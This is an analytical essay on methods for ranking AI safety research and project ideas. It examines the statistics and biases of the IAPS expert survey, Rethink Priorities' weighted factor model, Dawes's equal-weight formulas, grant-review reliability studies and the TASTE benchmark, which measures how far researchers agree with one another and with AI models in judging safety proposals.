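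Taking one point off a single tractability rating lowers an area's promise score by its mean importance divided by its number of tractability ratings. For CBRN evaluations, the drop is 4.67 ÷ 3, or 1.56. The area with the most ratings, detecting previously unmeasured or latent capabilities, has 16 on each question, so the same change lowers its promise score by only 0.27 and moves it from sixth place to seventh.

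Small samples also push areas towards both ends of a ranking, because there are few other ratings to balance an unusually high or low one. The eight areas with only three importance ratings rank 1st, 2nd, 12th, 68th, 70th, 74th, 75th and 76th. Some of these areas may really be among the best or worst, but sampling error would produce the same pattern.

The spread of the ratings helps show how large the error might be. O'Brien and colleagues write that they calculated standard deviations to measure consensus, but their appendix gives variances, and only for the five areas with the most agreement and the ten with the least. The table below converts some of these variances to standard deviations by taking their square roots.

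| Area | Ratings (importance, tractability) | Standard deviation, importance | Standard deviation, tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting latent capabilities | 16, 16 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 9, 9 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Datacenter security | 7, 7 | 1.46 | 1.51 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 7, 6 | 1.72 | 1.47 |
| Verifiable and robust architectures | 12, 12 | 1.62 | 1.72 |

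None of the top three areas appears in either list. For the areas that do, the standard error of promise (the typical size of the error from asking so few people) is roughly:

√(T² × sᵢ² ÷ nᵢ + I² × sₜ² ÷ nₜ)

Here I and T are the mean ratings for importance and tractability, sᵢ² and sₜ² are their variances, and nᵢ and nₜ are the numbers of ratings. The formula assumes that the errors in the two means are independent. For detecting latent capabilities, the area with the most ratings and the closest agreement, it gives a standard error of 0.82, so a 95% interval runs from about 17.0 to 20.2. If every other score stayed fixed, a score in that interval could rank anywhere from about third to 16th.

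Shrinking the 76 promise scores towards their average of 13.66 is a partial remedy. For example, each score could keep n ÷ (n + 3) of its distance from the average, where n is the smaller of the area's two rating counts. A score would keep half its distance when n is 3 and 84% when n is 16.

| Area | n | Reported promise | Score after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and scaling patterns | 3 | 21.25 | 17.5 |
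| CBRN evaluations | 3 | 20.22 | 16.9 |
| Evaluating deception and scheming | 4 | 20.19 | 17.4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 9 | 19.70 | 18.2 |
| Cyber evaluations | 4 | 19.13 | 16.8 |
| Detecting latent capabilities | 16 | 18.59 | 17.8 |

Oversight of agents moves into first place and detecting latent capabilities into second. This order depends on the choice of 3 in the fraction; with 1 instead, emergence and scaling would stay on top. All six areas remain well above average either way, which is a safer conclusion than any particular order.

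The published list of the 15 most promising areas also contains an error. O'Brien and colleagues say they included only areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions, but safety in multi-agent interactions, in 11th place, has a tractability of 3.86, and understanding how language models reason, in 12th, has 3.50. Applying the rule to the full results also gives 15 areas, but it replaces those two with the areas ranked 16th and 19th, which are transparency and communication protocols, and pluralistic value alignment, which tries to accommodate people with different values. As of January 2026, O'Brien and colleagues had not posted a new version since the original of 27 May 2025.

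### Experts rating their own fields

Most respondents probably rated work close to their own. O'Brien and colleagues found example publications for each area and invited their first authors to take part. Respondents chose which categories to rate. People usually go into a field because they think it matters, and they may also benefit if funders agree.

The researchers hoped that asking everyone to stay within their expertise would make this bias more uniform. If every group overrated its own field by the same amount, the ranking would change little, but a modest difference between groups can change it considerably. Suppose two fields both deserve 3.5 on each question, which gives a promise of 12.25. If specialists in one field add half a point to both ratings, its promise rises to 16. In the published results, a score of 12.25 would rank about 51st and a score of 16 about 19th.

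All the areas in the multi-agent category ranked in the top 30, which O'Brien and colleagues take as a sign that systems of many interacting AI agents need urgent attention. The five areas that mention such systems have between five and seven ratings on each question. Respondents chose whole categories to rate, so much the same seven people may have rated all five. Their agreement is evidence that specialists in multi-agent research think it important, but the survey has no data on whether anyone outside the specialty agrees.

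Theory is a counterexample, since people who chose that category gave most of its areas middling or low ratings. Specialists may not always favour their own field, or many of those respondents may not have been specialists. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right, because the survey was anonymous and didn't ask respondents which areas they worked in.

Some raters may also score more generously than others, so that one person's 4 means the same as another's 3. An area that happens to attract generous raters will then rank higher. If everyone had also rated the same five areas, the researchers could have measured how generous each person was and corrected for it. For future surveys, they suggest recruiting more broadly and asking respondents to name their own areas of expertise.

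### What the two questions leave out

The survey doesn't ask about neglectedness, but this omission is less serious than it looks because the tractability statement already specifies a sum of money. If respondents could say exactly what share of a problem an additional $10 million would solve, multiplying that share by the value of a full solution would give the value of spending the money. A separate neglectedness factor would then count neglectedness twice.

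In practice, respondents would have to know how much others already spend on an area and allow for it, and the results don't show whether they did. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless call evaluations of dangerous capabilities "undercapitalized" relative to their importance, although they did not compare funding levels. Their direct evidence from respondents is that five of the 31 who prioritised these approaches named a lack of money for top talent as the main bottleneck. They also note that companies, non-profits and governments were already working on evaluations. Open Philanthropy had given $25 million for tests of AI agents and invited proposals for another $40 million of safety research. A funder should therefore check current spending before treating a high promise score as evidence of a funding gap.

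The formula doesn't include confidence either, but confidence probably influences the ratings. Someone who is certain that an area would reduce risk just enough to count as "significant" should strongly agree and give it a 5. Someone who thinks another area might halve the risk, but isn't sure, may only agree and give it a 4. The scale measures agreement with a claim, so a small, certain benefit can score higher than a large, doubtful one. Like the 1–10 scale in ICE, it also compresses large differences in value. The best area can get at most five times the importance rating of the worst, while Cotton-Barratt cites estimates for health programmes in developing countries that differ by a factor of about 10,000.

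Respondents also had no way to subtract possible harm from their scores. Under IAPS's definition of importance, an area could score 5 even if the research also made AI more dangerous in other ways. One respondent worried that research on emergence and scaling, the top-ranked area, could help developers build more capable models and so offset its safety benefits. Hendrycks and his co-author analyse this concern separately for every area.

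Each tractability rating assumes $10 million for one area. Funding all 15 areas on the published list at that level would cost $150 million, and the survey doesn't estimate what $1 million would achieve in any of them. A funder with a smaller budget can't tell from the ranking whether to concentrate the money or spread it.

### The case for a rough ranking

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They received 53 responses, fewer than they had hoped, and they describe the results as directional and "one piece of evidence among many". They note that machine-learning academics may have favoured topics popular in their field. The survey closed just as new safety questions were emerging about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Respondents also proposed 16 research directions that weren't on the list of 105.

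The researchers argue that the results are still worth publishing because funders have to choose with or without a ranking. Earlier overviews described the field's research directions but did not rank them. Without a ranking, the researchers argue, money and attention tend to go to the most visible laboratories and already fashionable approaches, possibly at the expense of better but less well-known work. This is a good reason to publish rough results, although a survey of published authors can favour the same fashionable approaches.

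Some of the researchers' conclusions are too strong for results that are only directional. Respondents each rated about ten areas in fields they chose themselves, so they were very likely to rate at least one highly. The researchers nevertheless call it a strong signal that 52 of the 53 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. They also advise funders to support "scalable oversight tools" because of their high promise, but the five areas in their scalable oversight category rank between 32nd and 69th. That category covers the use of AI feedback and similar methods to supervise work that people can't easily check. The advice fits the results only if it refers to monitoring agents, which belongs to a different category.

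Cotton-Barratt treats the value of a piece of work as roughly the product of its area, its approach and its team. The survey covers only the area, so even a perfect ranking of areas would not determine which project to fund. The invented team's idea C, a repeat of a monitoring result, belongs to the fourth-ranked area, and idea A, a test for deliberate underperformance, belongs to the sixth. Idea B, a method for reading a model's goals from its internals, could count as feature and circuit analysis, which ranks 60th, or as validating and applying interpretability methods, which ranks 13th. The team would do better to use the survey as a first guess about importance and then rate each of the three projects individually.

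## Rethink Priorities: from 300 project ideas to 20

In 2023, the Existential Security Team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compared individual projects it might help to start, rather than whole areas of research as the IAPS survey did. It collected about 300 ideas and published 20 of them that June in *Concrete projects for reducing existential risk* (Davidsen Buhl and Kraprayoon, 2023).

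The team was looking for projects to found, many of which are not research. Its five favourites were improving security at leading AI companies, helping those companies coordinate on safety, preparing people for careers in AI policy, moving researchers from AI development into safety, and finding buyers for technology that protects against pandemics. Its method is still useful here, because a funder with 300 research proposals is just as short of time.

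### Five stages in about 100 hours

Three researchers spent about 100 hours on the whole exercise, with no more than about an hour on any one idea. They worked in stages:

| Stage | What the team did |
|---|---|
| 1. Collect | Gathered ideas, about 20% from its own brainstorming and 80% from other people |
| 2. Score | Three researchers rated the ideas in a weighted factor model, at about two minutes per idea |
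| 3. Ask experts | One or two trusted people in each field picked out top ideas that they thought especially promising or unpromising |
| 4. Look again | One researcher spent about 30 minutes on each of the top 30, using the same criteria, and another checked the reasoning |
| 5. Select | One researcher chose the public list and a provisional top five, which colleagues reviewed |

If all three researchers rated all 300 ideas, the scoring stage took 30 hours, or six minutes per idea. About 30 ideas went on to a longer review, which took at least another 15 hours. The team held back some of its favourites because they were confidential, sensitive or particularly risky, so the published 20 aren't simply the highest scorers.

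The first stage also shaped the result, because the team could only score ideas that people had submitted. About 40% of the original ideas concerned AI and 15% biosecurity, mainly because the team's contacts supplied more ideas about AI.

The post's appendix describes these stages but gives no weights, and the criteria appear elsewhere. Rethink Priorities (2023) lists the criteria for the team's 2022 model as existential risk reduction, cost, tractability, downside risk (the harm a project might do) and the organisation's comparative advantage. The team planned an improved version for 2023. Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* lists potential impact, cost, downside risk, neglectedness and "pilotability", presumably how easily a small trial could test the idea.

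In a comment under the post, a team member said that the impact score was "basically just a guess" and that the cost score usually came from a rough proxy. The team did not explicitly calculate cost-effectiveness, though Rethink Priorities has a separate model for doing so. Raters judged how much good a project would do if a team carried it out unusually well, at about the 90th percentile. Two projects could therefore get the same impact rating even if only one would work with an average team.

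A reader asked why the team had not published its scores. A team member replied that the inputs were extremely uncertain and that people would rely too heavily on a ranked list from a respected organisation. That worry is reasonable, but without the scores and weights, nobody outside the team can check how easily different inputs would change the ranking.

### Adding and multiplying the same ratings

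A weighted factor model multiplies each of an idea's ratings by a weight and adds up the results. Teams usually choose weights that add up to 1, rate every criterion on the same scale, and reverse criteria such as cost so that a higher rating is always better.

Suppose the invented team uses its old ratings for ideas A, B and C, with weights of 0.6 for impact and 0.2 each for confidence and ease. It could also combine the ratings by raising each one to the power of its weight and multiplying the results, which gives the weighted geometric mean.

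| Idea | Impact, confidence, ease | Weighted sum | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: test for deliberate underperformance | 6, 5, 7 | 3.6 + 1.0 + 1.4 = 6.0 | 5.97 |
| B: reading goals from a model's internals | 10, 1, 2 | 6.0 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 6.6 | 4.57 |
| C: repeat of a monitoring result | 3, 8, 9 | 1.8 + 1.6 + 1.8 = 5.2 | 4.55 |

Adding the ratings puts B first, because its 10 for impact makes up for very low ratings on the other two criteria. Multiplying them puts A first instead, because none of its ratings is very low. C, which narrowly won under ICE, comes last with either method.

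The post *Weighted Factor Models: Consider using the geometric mean* argues that adding factor scores can mislead when a project needs every factor in order to succeed. In a deliberately exaggerated example, a charity chooses a country in which to treat a fictional disease. The weighted sum favours a country with no cases at all, because it has few similar charities and would be an easy place to start one. The geometric mean gives that country a score of zero and picks one where the disease is common.

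Multiplying ratings is a poor choice when an idea can do well without scoring highly on everything, as with the post's example of a book that is exciting but not funny. The geometric mean also doesn't work with negative ratings, so a team that wants to record a project's expected harm as a negative number needs another method.

Commenters on the post add that multiplication is more sensitive to errors in individual ratings. If B's confidence rating rises from 1 to 2, its weighted sum rises by 3%, from 6.6 to 6.8, but its geometric mean rises by 15%, from 4.57 to 5.25. This is a serious drawback when the ratings took only two minutes. A team could instead set a minimum for each essential criterion, reject the ideas that fall short, and add the ratings of the rest.

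The choice of weights can matter just as much, because the team could make any of its three ideas rank first by changing only the weights. If confidence and ease equally split the weight left after impact, the weighted sum ranks C first when impact gets less than about 45%, A first between 45% and 53%, and B first above that.

### Dawes's case for simple sums

Despite these problems, there is good evidence that crude sums can predict better than people. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared predictions by human judges with several formulas that used the same information. The simplest formula weighted every input equally. Another used regression to find the weights that best fitted past cases.

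The table gives the correlation between each set of predictions and the outcomes. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.

| Outcome | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
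| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Equal weights beat the average judge in all five comparisons and beat regression in three out of four. Regression needs about 15 to 20 cases per input before its weights are reliable enough to beat equal ones, far more than a safety funder with a handful of finished projects has.

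The comparison of faculty ratings is weaker than it looks. The formula's 0.48 covers 111 students, but the admissions committee's 0.19 covers only 23 of those students. With so few, the committee's 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.6, which includes the formula's result. The other comparisons are stronger evidence. In the diagnosis study, for example, only 5 of 29 clinicians did better than equal weights.

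Dawes explains the pattern by arguing that people are good at choosing and measuring relevant information but bad at combining it. In one study he cites, expert doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did.

In his most famous example, researchers used just two inputs to predict whether couples were happy, subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) reports that 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often.

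The formula works only if its inputs have what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013), calls "some validity for predicting the outcome". Dawes also requires each input to have a known direction, so that a higher value predicts a better outcome whatever the other inputs are. The inputs also need comparable scales, which a team can achieve by subtracting each input's average from its scores and dividing by their standard deviation.

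A calculation shows how much the first condition matters. Suppose a model has five criteria that are unrelated to one another, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with a project's true value. Their equal-weight sum has a correlation of 5 × 0.3 ÷ √5 = 0.67, much higher than that of any one criterion. But if one criterion has a correlation of 0.5 and the other four are unrelated to true value, the sum has a correlation of only 0.5 ÷ √5 = 0.22, and the team would do better to use the one good criterion alone.

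Nobody knows which case is closer to Rethink Priorities' model. Test scores and college grades had a measurable relationship with later results, whereas the team has no such evidence for its guesses about impact. Dawes does defend simple sums for outcomes nobody can measure, provided people know which inputs matter and in which direction. He cites a dispute over which bullets the Denver police should use. Policymakers named the qualities they cared about, ballistics experts rated the bullets on them, and equal weights led to a choice all sides accepted. But the experts were rating physical properties, which they could judge far better than anyone can judge the impact of an AI project that nobody has founded yet.

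Dawes also found that exact weights usually make little difference, which seems to contradict the example of A, B and C. The explanation is that his result depends on inputs that do not pull against each other. Take two standardised criteria, X and Y, whose correlation is r. If one team ranks ideas by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, the correlation between their scores is:

(4 + 5r) ÷ (5 + 4r)

This gives 0.8 when X and Y are unrelated, but 0.5 when r is −0.5 and zero when r is −0.8. In the invented example, the idea with the highest impact is also the least certain and the hardest. This is often true of ambitious research ideas, so a team should test several sets of weights before relying on Dawes's reassurance.

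### What a 40% chance of rejection means

Davidsen Buhl and Kraprayoon's post gives the team's very rough estimate that there was about a 40% chance it would drop any given idea on the published list after another 5 to 10 hours of study. At that rate, it would drop about eight of the 20. If the same chance applied independently to each of the five favourites, the team would drop two of them on average and keep all five only 8% of the time.

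The 40% roughly matched the team's experience in late 2022. In that round, according to Rethink Priorities (2022), the team cut a few hundred ideas to slightly over 100 by removing duplicates and weak or vague suggestions, then scored the remaining ideas and completed 13 investigations of about 10 hours each. If the estimate rests mainly on those 13, it reflects about five rejected ideas, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 70%.

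With this much uncertainty, the difference between 7th and 12th place means very little. The team could reasonably sort ideas into those worth several more hours, those to keep in reserve and those to drop for now. In 2022 it similarly grouped projects by their average rank and by how much the scorers disagreed. It also chose some ideas for further research because their scores varied widely. An idea that one scorer puts near the top and another near the bottom may deserve more study than one that everybody finds fairly good.

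Screening in stages makes sense because careful study takes a long time. Spending five to 10 hours on each of the 20 published ideas would take 100 to 200 hours, at least as long as the whole exercise. Doing the same for all 300 would take 1,500 to 3,000 hours. Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps found charities, also narrowed its ideas before recommending any. According to its 2023 account of prioritising health security ideas, it cut nearly 200 to a shortlist of six.

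The estimate covers only one kind of mistake. The team also expected that some ideas it had left out were much more promising than it realised, but gave no figure for this. Studying ten randomly chosen rejected ideas for 5 to 10 hours each would have added 50 to 100 hours of work and shown whether the team was rejecting good ideas because of its two-minute ratings.

### The team leader's second thoughts

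Ben Snodin, who led the team and now goes by Benedict Bruckamp, wrote in his December 2023 retrospective, *Incubating AI x-risk projects*, that the weighted factor model "wasn't the best choice". He would rather have tried harder to understand the views of people central to work on existential risk from AI, or learned one area in depth before considering specific projects.

When a reader asked why, Snodin gave four reasons, calling his answer an intuition-based "hot take". He recalled that the model's results were not very different from the team's first intuitions. The researchers had a limited understanding of each project when they rated it. People at the centre of the field have a lot of context, which he thinks more than makes up for the risk of bias and groupthink. Deciding what to do about an idea, and who should lead it, also takes a deep understanding of the project and its field.

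His second reason is the most damaging, because it concerns the condition that Dawes's formula needs. A researcher who knows little about a project may form one general impression in two minutes and let it influence all five ratings. The total would then mostly reflect that impression, which would also explain why the results felt so familiar. The first reason is weaker by itself, because a model and intuition can agree when both are right, and nobody tested either against actual outcomes.

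Central figures may know more about each project, but they share contacts and assumptions, and the IAPS survey shows how hard it is to tell expertise from enthusiasm for one's own field. A team could combine the two approaches by asking several well-informed people to rate each criterion separately before they discuss the idea.

The model also had some advantages that Snodin's criticism doesn't affect. It let a small team consider ideas from many outside sources, which supplied most of the 300. Davidsen Buhl and Kraprayoon wanted to be open about the process and invite criticism, and their post gives a short case for each project along with the doubts about it. One commenter praised the team for comparing ideas at all, instead of publishing whatever sounded good. The ranking also took little time. Rethink Priorities spent about 2.5 person-years on the incubation programme between April and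 December 2023, and the 100 hours of prioritisation were equal to about 2% of that, at 1,800 working hours a year.

The team spent most of its later effort finding out what the first ratings had missed. Snodin says that ideas needed far more work than expected before the team felt confident in them, and that at least one area was more crowded than a fairly thorough check had suggested. Of the original 300 or so ideas, the team seriously considered 19, looked for founders for four, and was about to launch one with an outside team. It also ran an AI advocacy project itself.

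By the end of 2023, Rethink Priorities was moving away from incubation. Snodin said this was mainly because funding was scarcer than he had expected, AI projects were hard for a team of generalists to incubate, and there were fewer strong founders than he had hoped. Some ideas, such as new research agendas, needed an existing organisation more than a founder. He did not give the ranking method as a main reason, so the end of the programme is weak evidence about how well that method worked.

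The project with outside founders aimed to help university students enter careers in US AI policy. Its two founders planned a four-to-six-month pilot starting in January 2024, according to Manifund's *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US*. The project closely resembles field building for AI policy, one of the team's five favourite ideas. This is only weak evidence that the ranking worked, because the team looked for founders only for ideas it already favoured.

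## TASTE: do AI safety researchers agree on which proposals are better?

The leader of Rethink Priorities' team would rather have relied on people who know the field well, but that only helps if they agree. In 2026, Baig and colleagues tested for such agreement with TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), because their benchmark for AI models needed human judgements consistent enough to serve as an answer key.

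### Four readers for each proposal

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 read the 93 project ideas from the company's fellowship and suggested questions that could have led to them. Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own and kept 45 in total. The model then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of selection, mostly by AI models, reduced these to three per question. This left 135 proposals of roughly 280 words each.

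Ten researchers from MATS, a research fellowship, and Constellation, a research centre, judged the proposals. They had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them read each set of three proposals and gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). Each reader also gave one confidence rating for the whole set: weak, medium or strong.

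The four readers then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and each revised their own scores and confidence. For every five questions, researchers spent 90 minutes working alone and 60 minutes in discussion, or about 10 minutes per proposal. A commenter on Baig and colleagues' post doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion.

To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two readers in the other pair. Those readers had never discussed the proposals with the first researcher, so neither could have influenced the other's preference through discussion. Guessing would give 50% agreement. The table below covers proposals that answer the same question, leaves out ties, and gives the number of comparisons in brackets. The combined figures for two-point gaps are averages of the other three columns,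 weighted by the number of comparisons.

| Judgements compared | Weak confidence | Medium | Strong | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 56% (109) | 49% (149) | 59% (70) | 53% (328) |
| After discussion | 46% (91) | 42% (136) | 68% (58) | 49% (285) |
| Before discussion, scores at least two points apart | 53% (33) | 50% (52) | 46% (26) | 50% (111) |
| After discussion, scores at least two points apart | 52% (20) | 45% (47) | 83% (18) | 55% (85) |

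Overall, researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards. The 95% intervals are about 48% to 58% and 43% to 55%, so both results are compatible with guessing. For preferences held with strong confidence after discussion, agreement was 68%, with an interval of about 56% to 80%. The real uncertainty is larger, because these intervals are calculated as if all comparisons were independent, even though many involve the same people and proposals.

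The paper has two sets of sample sizes. One chart lists 65 strong-confidence preferences after discussion, while the text and a more detailed chart use 58. The 65 appears to include preferences that could not be checked because the other pair had scored both proposals equally, so 58 is the right number for judging how precise the 68% is.

### Why stated confidence is a weak filter

Before discussion, researchers' self-reported confidence was not a reliable guide to whether others agreed with them. Agreement was 56% when confidence was weak, 49% when it was medium and 59% when it was strong. Even the 59% has an interval of about 47% to 71%, which includes chance. When researchers were strongly confident before discussion and scored two proposals at least two points apart, others agreed with them only 46% of the time.

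This matters for ICE scores, where the invented team's confidence ratings of 8 for idea C (the repeat of a monitoring result) and 5 for idea A (the test for deliberate underperformance) favour C by a factor of 1.6. TASTE does not support such a sliding scale. At most, it supports a yes-or-no filter that keeps a judgement if the person who made it still feels strongly confident after a colleague has challenged it. It did not test evidence-based confidence.

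The strict filter also leaves very few judgements. With four readers per question, 45 questions and three possible pairs of proposals per question, there could have been 540 preferences. After discussion, only 65 (12%) were clear preferences held with strong confidence. Only 19 of those also had a two-point gap, and 18 of the 19 could be checked. A funder who relied only on judgements that pass this filter would have no usable opinion on most of its applications.

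Keeping only strong-confidence preferences also changes how much each researcher counts towards the result. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons behind the 68%. Other readers agreed with this researcher on 62% of those, only slightly more than the 59% for all of the researcher's preferences before discussion. Six others supplied the remaining 28 comparisons, with agreement of about 75%. The last three researchers supplied none, although two of them had above-average agreement before discussion, at 58% and 60%. Agreement was higher after filtering for all seven researchers who had any strong-confidence preferences, but four of them supplied only two to four comparisons each.

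Researchers may also be more confident when the choice is easier. If judges make independent mistakes, 53% agreement means that each is right about 62% of the time, so even a perfect judge would agree with them only about 62% of the time. The 68% agreement on confident judgements is higher than that, which suggests that researchers feel most confident about comparisons that other people also find easier. With only 58 comparisons, though, the difference could be luck.

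### A two-point gap

Among strong-confidence judgements after discussion, agreement rose from 68% to 83% when the overall scores differed by at least two points. The 83% is based on only 18 comparisons, 15 of them in agreement, and its 95% interval runs from about 61% to 94%.

Baig and colleagues therefore also compared proposals written for different questions, which gave them many more pairs. Often no single outside reader had scored both proposals, so they took a score for each from a reader in the opposing pair and checked which was higher. A two-point gap raised this estimate from 64% to 79%, while the number of comparisons fell from 830 to 135. (The chart that lists 65 and 19 for proposals on the same question lists 914 and 147 here.)

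These larger numbers are less reassuring than they look because many pairs reuse the same scores. A researcher who is strongly confident on 10 questions has scored 30 proposals, and those 30 scores form 405 pairs from different questions.

The pattern is still plausible. Of the 1,071 overall scores that researchers gave before and after discussion, 72% were a 2 or a 3, so one-point differences were common and easy to reverse, while a gap such as 4 versus 2 was rarer. This is another reason to sort ideas into a few broad groups instead of ranking them by single points. A team should also discuss the proposals first, because a two-point gap did not increase agreement before discussion.

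### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions. Fable 5, another Anthropic model, summarised the disagreements and assigned each a main cause, so the shares below are approximate.

| Main cause | Share of 129 disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weighting of importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
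| Other reasons | 19% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or unfamiliarity with earlier work. A short discussion can resolve many of these, but clearer proposals and a quick literature search would resolve some of them with less effort.

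Another 44% came from different expectations or different weights, which can leave two people disagreeing even when they fully understand each other. In one discussion, one researcher preferred a simple first step, checking directly whether attempts to get round a model's safeguards leave detectable traces. The other found this unoriginal and favoured a proposal that built on a more specific finding. Both kept their original rankings, although the first researcher now scored the two proposals equally.

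A funder could settle how much novelty counts, for example by setting its weight in a weighted factor model. But two researchers who expect different results from idea B, the method for reading a model's goals from its internals, will still rate it differently under any formula. A pilot is more likely than another round of scoring to bring their ratings closer.

### Discussion or a simple average?

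Averaging two people's scores takes no extra time, while discussion took up 40% of the researchers' hours in this study. In the paper's appendix, Baig and colleagues compare the two by taking strong-confidence preferences from before discussion and averaging each researcher's scores with their discussion partner's. Agreement with the other pair was 57% on 44 comparisons, compared with 59% without averaging and 68% for strong-confidence preferences after discussion.

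They conclude that discussion adds information that individual scores lack. This is plausible, given how many disagreements began with a misreading, but the evidence is weak. The 95% interval for the 11-point difference is about −8 to 30 points. The two groups of judgements also differ, because researchers could change their confidence after talking. The 68% excludes researchers who lost confidence in a preference, whereas the averages include everyone who felt sure at the start.

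### Grant reviewers disagree too

Low agreement is common among scientific reviewers. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) studied how 43 reviewers rated 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. The reviewers showed no agreement about the applications' quality. Despite having the same instructions, they also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

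Discussion among NIH grant reviewers had an effect similar to the one in TASTE. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) had four panels of experienced NIH reviewers assess the same pool of applications. Members of each panel agreed more after talking, but different panels agreed less. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) gives the results as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion. Afterwards it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them, so a funder that saw only one panel would have mistaken its members' agreement for reliability.

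*Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, by Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, points out that the 2018 NIH study used only strong applications, all of which eventually won funding. The study therefore doesn't show that reviewers never agree, because reviewers who can easily separate good applications from bad ones may still be unable to rank the best. In data on 72 biomedical applications of all qualities, Erosheva and her co-authors estimated the reliability of a single reviewer at 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the statistical method. When they looked only at the top applications, several estimates fell to zero.

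The same objection applies to TASTE, which selected its 135 proposals from 80 per question and so had already removed the weakest. Researchers reading all of a funder's applications would probably agree more than 53% of the time, but that higher agreement would not help much with the hard choices near the funding cutoff.

The grant studies measure reliability and TASTE measures agreement on pairs, but a rough conversion is possible. If scores follow a normal distribution and two reviewers' scores have a correlation of ρ, they put a random pair of proposals in the same order with probability:

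½ + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π

Agreement of 53% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09, close to the NIH panels' 0.08 before discussion. In a much larger study, *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and estimated the reliability of a single review at 0.18 to 0.29. By the same formula, two of those reviewers would agree on 56% to 59% of pairs, which is a little above TASTE's result and within or just outside its margin of error.

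Averaging more reviews raises reliability, but slowly. If one review has reliability R, the average of k independent reviews has reliability kR ÷ (1 + (k − 1)R). Hesselberg and colleagues used this formula to calculate that the Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. At TASTE's reliability of 0.09, a funder would need about 30 reviewers, or about 10 at the top of TASTE's 95% interval. Few safety funders could find that many qualified reviewers for every proposal.

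The Norwegian results also suggest that giving researchers proposals from their own narrow specialities, as Baig and colleagues recommend for future studies, might not increase agreement. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but their disagreement was 15% higher. This doesn't make specialists worse judges, since they may have received more complex applications or noticed problems that others missed, but it does mean that a funder shouldn't expect expertise to produce consensus.

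Correcting for generous and harsh reviewers, another common suggestion, would have reduced disagreement in Norway by only about 1.5%. Most of the variation came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications.

### A benchmark for AI judges

To test AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs of proposals where a researcher was highly confident after discussion and gave scores at least two points apart. One proposal appeared in 40 of the resulting 166 pairs and another in 36, so they limited each proposal to 10 appearances, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. The researcher's preference in each pair counts as the correct answer.

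Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match these answers 77% of the time, based on the 85 pairs where the other readers' scores were not tied. Other ways of choosing which surplus pairs to drop gave estimates between 70% and 82%. They also report a more conventional measure, which uses only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. It gives 83% but covers just 50 of the 92 pairs.

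The 77% is probably too optimistic a forecast for new proposals. The study compared many combinations of confidence, discussion and score gap, then built the benchmark from the one with the highest agreement. Part of that combination's advantage is probably luck, and measuring how much would require fresh data. The team collected ratings for 24 more questions from four of the ten researchers, using a slightly different method. Agreement was much lower, so the team considered those data lower in quality and left them out of the main results. That reasoning is partly circular, because low agreement was also the problem under study.

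The answer key also depends heavily on two researchers, who supplied 65 of the 92 answers. A model that scores well predicts what they, and to some extent their colleagues, prefer. If researchers from the same two communities overrate the same kinds of proposal, a model can score well by making the same mistake.

All 19 models tested, the newest dating from 24 July 2026, scored below the human estimate. Fable 5 came first with 60%, then Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the order of the models means little. The models averaged 52%, and the best of 19 models guessing at random would typically score about 60%.

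Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. As it spent more effort on reasoning, its score rose from 48% to 60% when it compared two proposals, and from 46% to 58% when it scored them one at a time. It was the only model to improve with effort in both tests.

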